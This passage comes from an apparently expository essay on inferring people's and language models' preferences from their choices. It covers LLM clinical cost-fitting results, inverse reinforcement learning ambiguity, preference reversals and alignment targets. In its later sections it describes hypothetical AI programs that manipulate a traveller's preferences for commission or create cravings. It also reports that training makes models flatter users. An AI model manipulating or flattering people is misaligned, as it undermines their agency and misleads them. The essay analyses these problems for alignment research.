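- *p* × the cost of a missed illness, if it rules the illness out,
- the cost of deferring, if it defers.

The researchers assume that the model usually picks the action with the lowest expected loss, with random noise as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and find the losses that best explain its decisions. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. The model should rule out the illness when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it when the probability is above 50%, and defer in between. If the model instead ruled out the illness up to a probability of 25%, the researchers would infer a loss of only 2 for a missed illness, since 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, the loss for deferring.

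Researchers tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on decisions about heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant colic. They also asked each model directly how bad a missed illness is relative to a false alarm. Every model rated a missed illness as relatively worse than its decisions implied.

The paper treats this gap as a failure of models to describe their own objectives. But the question in the prompt was what the costs "should be" in a clinical decision support system, not which costs the model used. A doctor could recommend more caution than they practice and still know their own habits. Whatever the cause of the gap, a hospital that relied on the stated costs would misunderstand how the model makes decisions.

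The next table shows the percentage of decisions that match the action with the lowest cost, under the stated costs and under the fitted costs. For the last two columns, the prompt also gave the probability of illness, and the researchers refitted the costs to the new decisions.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, model's own probability given | Fitted costs, true probability given |
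|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. Some of the matches also come from models that deferred almost every time. A deferral cost near zero fits such a model's decisions well, but gives little evidence of how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

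The models deferred less when the prompt stated the probability, so their implied cost of deferring rose. This happened even when the number was their own earlier estimate, which added no medical information. The models may not have used that estimate when they first decided, or a number in the prompt may make a decision seem more justified. Random error in the estimates is a less likely explanation, because averaging five estimates per patient changed the original cost ratios by less than 2%.

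Yamin and colleagues also tried to steer the models by putting a set of costs in the prompt. The implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target most often, though its implied costs moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to adjust too little, Llama to overshoot, and DeepSeek to move in the wrong direction.

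The researchers then predicted how much each prompt would reduce the harm from wrong decisions. For prompts that supplied costs, they assumed that the model would adopt those costs and keep its beliefs, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reduction. For prompts that supplied the true probability, they assumed that only the model's beliefs would change, and the correlation was −0.26. This correlation rose to 0.75 when they let the costs change too, but partly because they estimated the new costs from the decisions they were predicting.

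A flight program could have the same problem. Adding an accurate forecast of delays to its prompt may also change how the model weighs a missed meeting against an early start. Ordinary code that combines the forecast with a stored utility function, as in DeLLMa's last step, would keep that tradeoff fixed.

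## What consistent answers still leave undetermined

Researchers who inferred a model's utility function from its diagnoses had to assume that it usually picked the action with the highest expected utility. Every method of inferring a utility function needs an assumption about how a respondent turns goals into choices. Collecting more answers, or more consistent ones, does not show whether that assumption is true.

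### Different goals, same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its behavior. The goal is expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount γ (below 1) for every step of delay. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the whole set of reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal.

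Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture on that paper, derives the condition for belonging to this set. Let V(s′) be the total reward the agent can expect from situation s′ onward if it keeps behaving as it does. Its behavior is optimal if, in every situation s, its usual action leads to an expected V at least as high as any other action a would:

Σ P(s′ | s, usual action) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

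If every situation earns the same reward, c, then V is c / (1 − γ) everywhere and the two sides are equal. Any behavior is optimal, because the agent gets the same reward whatever it does.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, such as the choice of zero and unit on a utility scale, and better-chosen observations remove some of the rest. In the flight program's first example, the earliest flight was also the cheapest, so a traveller who always took it might have wanted to leave early or to save money. Her choice on a day when the dawn flight costs $320 and the midday flight $90 would show which. But this works only if the program starts with the correct assumption that she picks what suits her best.

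### Flights she says she hates

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all the person's skill, laziness and bias. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

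Suppose the traveller always books the 6:00 flight, even when the 10:00 flight costs the same, and complains each time that she hates getting up for it. At least four explanations fit her bookings.

| Her goal | How she turns it into bookings | Best flight for her |
|---|---|---|
| To leave early | Picks the best option | Dawn |
| To avoid leaving early | Picks the worst option | Mid-morning |
| None | Books dawn whatever her goal | Any |
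| To sleep, and to arrive on time | Overestimates the risk of delays | Mid-morning |

Her complaints don't show which explanation is right, because complaining is also behavior, and the first explanation can add that she enjoys complaining. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behavior, given a suitable planner. They prove it in one line, by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behavior. A program that can't rule out any of these reward functions has no safe choice, because whatever it does, its regret under at least one of them is at least half the largest regret possible.

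Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, favors the wrong ones. Any planner and reward function that together produce the traveller's behavior must contain at least enough information to describe that behavior. A program that contains this description needs only a few more lines to add "her goal is to do exactly this, and she picks the best option". The first three explanations are therefore about as short as an explanation can be. The fourth has to specify how much she overestimates delays, and when. If that takes 40 more bits, and each bit again halves the probability, the odds against the fourth explanation are about a trillion to one.

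Even an observer who found the sensible explanation of a person's behavior would struggle to rule out another, in which the reward function has the opposite sign and the planner reverses it again before acting. Behavior is the same under both explanations, and the two reversals add only a few bits to the description, so simplicity barely helps to distinguish what the person wants from its exact opposite.

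The short explanations have been proven to exist, given a programming language in which their basic operations are short, but it is a conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. The conjecture is plausible because a realistic account of human error needs so much detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to include the fact that the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. When Slovic and Tversky discussed Allais's lotteries with participants in 1974, the participants differed on which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

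People may still know what the traveller wants. Her friends, for example, would dismiss the second and third explanations at once. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree in such judgments must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from behavior alone.

One candidate is resource rationality, the idea that apparent mistakes come from sensible use of limited time and attention. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it may avoid the problem. On this view, the traveller might rebook her last flight because comparing flights is tedious, and a choice made after an hour's thought would be better evidence of what she wants. This would rule out the traveller who picks the worst option on purpose. But giving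 more weight to considered choices is itself a normative assumption, even if a reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann also thought the approach would be extremely difficult to carry out.

Looking at how an agent reaches its decisions can help. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because few hands beat hers. Or she may want to please him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. These goals are opposites but produce the same move. In the first case she judges her chances from the cards, and in the second from Bob's manner. Someone who could read her reasoning as code could therefore tell which goal she had, provided that a variable named "probability of winning" actually represented that probability.

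### What a language model could add

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people who do things they say they hate, so they could supply the assumptions that the traveller's friends use. This is a more limited role than in Barnett's idea, where the model is a complete value function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor something similar. They think language models alone would be poor models of people, but could contribute information about concepts such as helpfulness to a more structured model of human decisions.

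This reply is compatible with the proof. A model's training text includes millions of people's judgments about what other people want. A designer who uses the model this way treats those judgments as mostly right, rather than just as more behavior to explain, and that is a normative assumption. The designer also inherits the disagreements among the people who made the judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways. They also note that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

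Part of what the model contributes is open to testing. Suppose it attributes the dawn bookings to fear of delays with probability 0.6, to habit with 0.3 and to a real liking for early flights with 0.1. The program then offers a free guarantee of a taxi and a later meeting if the 10:00 flight is delayed. The model predicts, before she answers, that she would switch to that flight with probability 0.8 if she fears delays, 0.2 if she acts from habit, and 0.05 if she likes early flights. If she switches, the probability of fear rises to

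(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.88.

Researchers could check whether the model's confidence in its predictions matches how often they come true, over many travellers and many such offers. They would need to, given how overconfident models were about people's trade-offs in the tests of starting estimates. They could also check whether the attributions change with the order of the evidence or the traveller's stated nationality.

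No such test would rule out a version of the fear explanation with both signs reversed. It predicts the same switch, so its odds relative to the original remain those the language model assigned at the start. The traveller's own verdict ("yes, I was just worried about the meeting") is good evidence only for someone who already assumes that she generally knows and reports what she wants. That assumption is easy to accept for booking flights, but harder to accept for someone with an addiction, where people disagree about which of the person's choices express what they want.

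### Beliefs, utilities and carelessness

Even without these extreme possibilities, ordinary choices mix three things that a program might need to estimate separately: the respondent's beliefs about how likely each outcome is, their utilities for the outcomes, and how strongly they tend to pick the option with the highest expected utility. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, examines how well choices can separate them. The method assumes that the respondent has all three, and it measures the strength of the tendency with a number, α. For two options, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice from the gap in expected utility multiplied by α. At α = 0 the respondent chooses at random, and at very high values they almost always pick the option with higher expected utility. Helzner sets the worst outcome's utility at 0 and the best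 at 1, so that α has a fixed unit.

Suppose the traveller's worst outcome is missing her meeting (utility 0) and her best is arriving rested and on time (utility 1). The dawn flight gets her there tired but on time, with utility *v*. The mid-morning flight leads to the worst outcome if it is delayed, which she thinks has probability *p*, and to the best outcome otherwise. The dawn flight's advantage in expected utility is therefore *v* − (1 − *p*).

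| Utility of arriving tired | Believed chance of delay | α | Picks dawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 10 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 5 | 73% |

These three travellers choose dawn equally often, but they need different help. For instance, an accurate forecast might change the second traveller's booking without affecting how much she minds being tired.

Many different choices narrow the possible values of α, beliefs and utilities, but not equally. In Helzner's simulations, where the true values were known, the estimates of α were good, and their 90% intervals contained the true value in 45 of 50 tests. Beliefs and utilities remained poorly determined because an error in one could offset an error in the other.

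When a question states the odds, as with the standby ticket, the respondent's beliefs no longer matter. Helzner proves that enough sufficiently varied lotteries of this kind solve the problem for utilities given unlimited data, but they hardly helped with realistic amounts. Across 100 simulated datasets, replacing 25 of 50 choices without stated odds with lotteries narrowed the intervals for utilities by about 0.8%. By contrast, going from 25 to 50 choices without stated odds cut the error in α by 27%. Helzner had not optimized these lotteries. Asking someone to choose between a certain middle outcome and an even chance of the best and worst, which Helzner suggests for future work, might do much better.

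Even unlimited data may not determine a model's beliefs. Helzner also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on choosing insurance claims to investigate and on gambles with urns whose contents were partly unknown. The statistical model of their beliefs had 64 free parameters in the first task and 96 in the second. The 30 options in each task could supply at most 29 independent comparisons of expected utility, so many different sets of beliefs would fit equally well however often the language models answered.

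The estimates of α were still usable. GPT-4o's estimate fell from about 110 to 52 on the urn task as Helzner raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Claude's estimates showed no clear trend, but on the insurance task the study could not have reliably detected even a trend as large as GPT-4o's. Helzner did not test newer models.

The urn task also has a version of the traveller's problem. A model that avoids urns with unknown contents may dislike not knowing the odds, or may believe those urns are probably bad. In the analysis, a dislike of unknown odds can appear as pessimistic beliefs, and whatever those beliefs don't explain can appear as a lower α. Helzner therefore draws no conclusion about the models' attitude to uncertainty, and warns against reading α as a general score for rationality.

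Passing a consistency test doesn't resolve any of this. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) describes an axiom, due to Echenique and Saito, that a set of choices satisfies exactly when some combination of beliefs and utilities fits it. Satisfying the axiom shows that at least one such combination exists, but not which one is the person's.

### Preferences made by the question

All of these methods assume that the traveller has a preference before anyone asks. The preference reversals mentioned earlier, in which people choose a likely small prize but put a higher price on an unlikely large one, cast doubt on this. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, were among the first to produce them. One of their pairs offered

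- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, or
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). In the first experiment, 173 students chose between bets in six such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73%) asked a higher price for the other bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% never made it. The students had rated their preferences just as strong in the pairs they later reversed as in the others, so indifference is a poor explanation for the reversals.

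Carelessness doesn't explain the reversals either. Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that each student truly preferred the safer bet with some probability *p* and made random mistakes, at possibly different rates, in choosing and in pricing. To fit the data from the first experiment, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. The reversals also persisted when 14 students played for real money after long instructions and reminders of their earlier answers. Six always reversed in the predicted direction, and five sometimes did.

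Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that the two questions set off different calculations. A person naming a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts downward, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chances of winning count for more. Each calculation can be quite stable. In one of their interview transcripts, a student had chosen the safer bet all three times, but he priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. He was satisfied with both his choices and his prices. A program that asked him only for choices, or only for prices, would have found his answers consistent, but the two methods would have produced opposite rankings.

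If people price the riskier bet too high because they adjust too little, their choices may be closer than their prices to what they want. The interviews give this some support. Of the 11 students whom the researchers pressed about their reversals, six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after seeing how someone could use their answers to drain their points, and two insisted that both answers reflected their feelings. But the interviewers pushed increasingly hard for consistency, so the interviews may have produced some of the revised preferences.

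Lichtenstein and Slovic advise being suspicious of any utilities inferred from prices or choices, because those utilities are likely to change with the type of question. They also decline to call the students irrational, since rough methods save effort and usually do little harm.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that people construct preferences from more basic values and reasons. In their account, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against one another where possible, and then decides. The traveller might rate a flight separately on rest, money and time with her family, and settle the trade-off only when she has to book. If this is right, a program should try to learn her standards as well as her final choices, because the standards would help it predict what she would think of an overnight coach. It should also allow for some comparisons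 having no answer yet.

### Preferences the program can change

If questions can help form preferences, recommendations can too. Suppose one flight program learns that the traveller likes mid-morning departures and books them. Another earns a commission on dawn flights and spends months praising early starts as productive, until she prefers them. Each program then books her favorite flight, so its regret is 0 under her current utility function. The second program's regret is 0.4 under her original one.

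*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that an aim defined only as satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want. Measuring success by the traveller's original preferences would expose the second program, but it would also tie the first to those preferences even if the traveller's own later changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticizes current training methods for fixing preferences in this way, because users and their world keep changing after training ends.

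A program doesn't need a commission to have a reason to influence people. Armstrong and Mindermann show how uncertainty about someone's goals can supply one. Suppose the program assigns a 1% probability to the idea that any craving it creates counts as a real goal. Serving the traveller's existing wishes has a value of 1. Making her crave airport lounges, which are easy to book, would be worth 50 if the craving counts, and 0.9 if it doesn't because some of her existing wishes would go unmet. The expected value of creating the craving is

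0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1.39,

so the program creates it.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose to detect such cases by regret. An action overrides a person's goals if it puts them in a situation where their own behavior serves those goals badly. This fits manipulative advertising, which leads people to buy things they don't want and the advertiser to conclude that they like them. But the test requires knowing the person's real goals, and the main argument of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows that behavior can't reveal these. The test also classifies too much as overriding. It counts a program that leaves an imperfect person alone without correcting their mistakes, yet it might not count one that takes control away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination.

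Changes in preference are easier to handle when they come from new information. If the traveller discovers that she sleeps well on planes, a program can aim for what she would want if better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't help when the new preference is no better informed than the old one. People adapt to what is available, including in oppressive or addictive surroundings, and they choose to change their tastes, for instance by practising an art until they appreciate it. Averaging over a person's past, present and future preferences would require weights that nobody knows how to set.

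### Preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems that assist people across many areas of life. They argue that such a system should instead meet the standards of its role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good assistant, for example, doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to help harm others.

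*Position* (2026) argues that developers already do something like this under another name. The people who rate a chat model's replies in training mostly judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or faithful to the instructions. These are judgments about good assistance, and they reveal little about what the raters want for themselves. The paper also cites evidence that this kind of training often makes models flatter users, which suggests that ratings can fail to measure good assistance too.

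Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have an answer for defenders of utility functions who might object that incomplete preferences invite exploitation. They use a rule from recent work in decision theory, which is never to accept something worse than an option you have already turned down. Suppose the traveller can't rank a mid-morning flight against a night train, because one is comfortable and the other lets her see a friend on the way. She might swap the flight for the train, and then the train for the same flight with an extra $5 fee. Under the rule, she refuses the second swap because she has already given up the flight without the fee, so she avoids the loss without having to rank the flight against the train.

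The disagreement is small for flights alone, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count travel planning among the narrow tasks in which people are usually willing to trade one value against another, so a single numerical scale is acceptable. They are more concerned with choices such as whether to stay in a democracy and risk poverty or to emigrate to a secure country without political freedom. Someone may have no ranking of those two lives, and a program that assigned each a number would impose one.

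Their alternative still depends on much of what they criticize. An assistant that meets every standard of its role must still find out when the traveller wants to fly, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. The standards also have to come from people's judgments, which may depend on how people are asked and may change under the influence of the systems the standards are meant to govern. A rule against manipulating the traveller would forbid the commission-driven program's campaign for early starts, which her current utility function can't do. But enforcing that rule would require distinguishing informing her from manipulating her, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that the line is not obvious.
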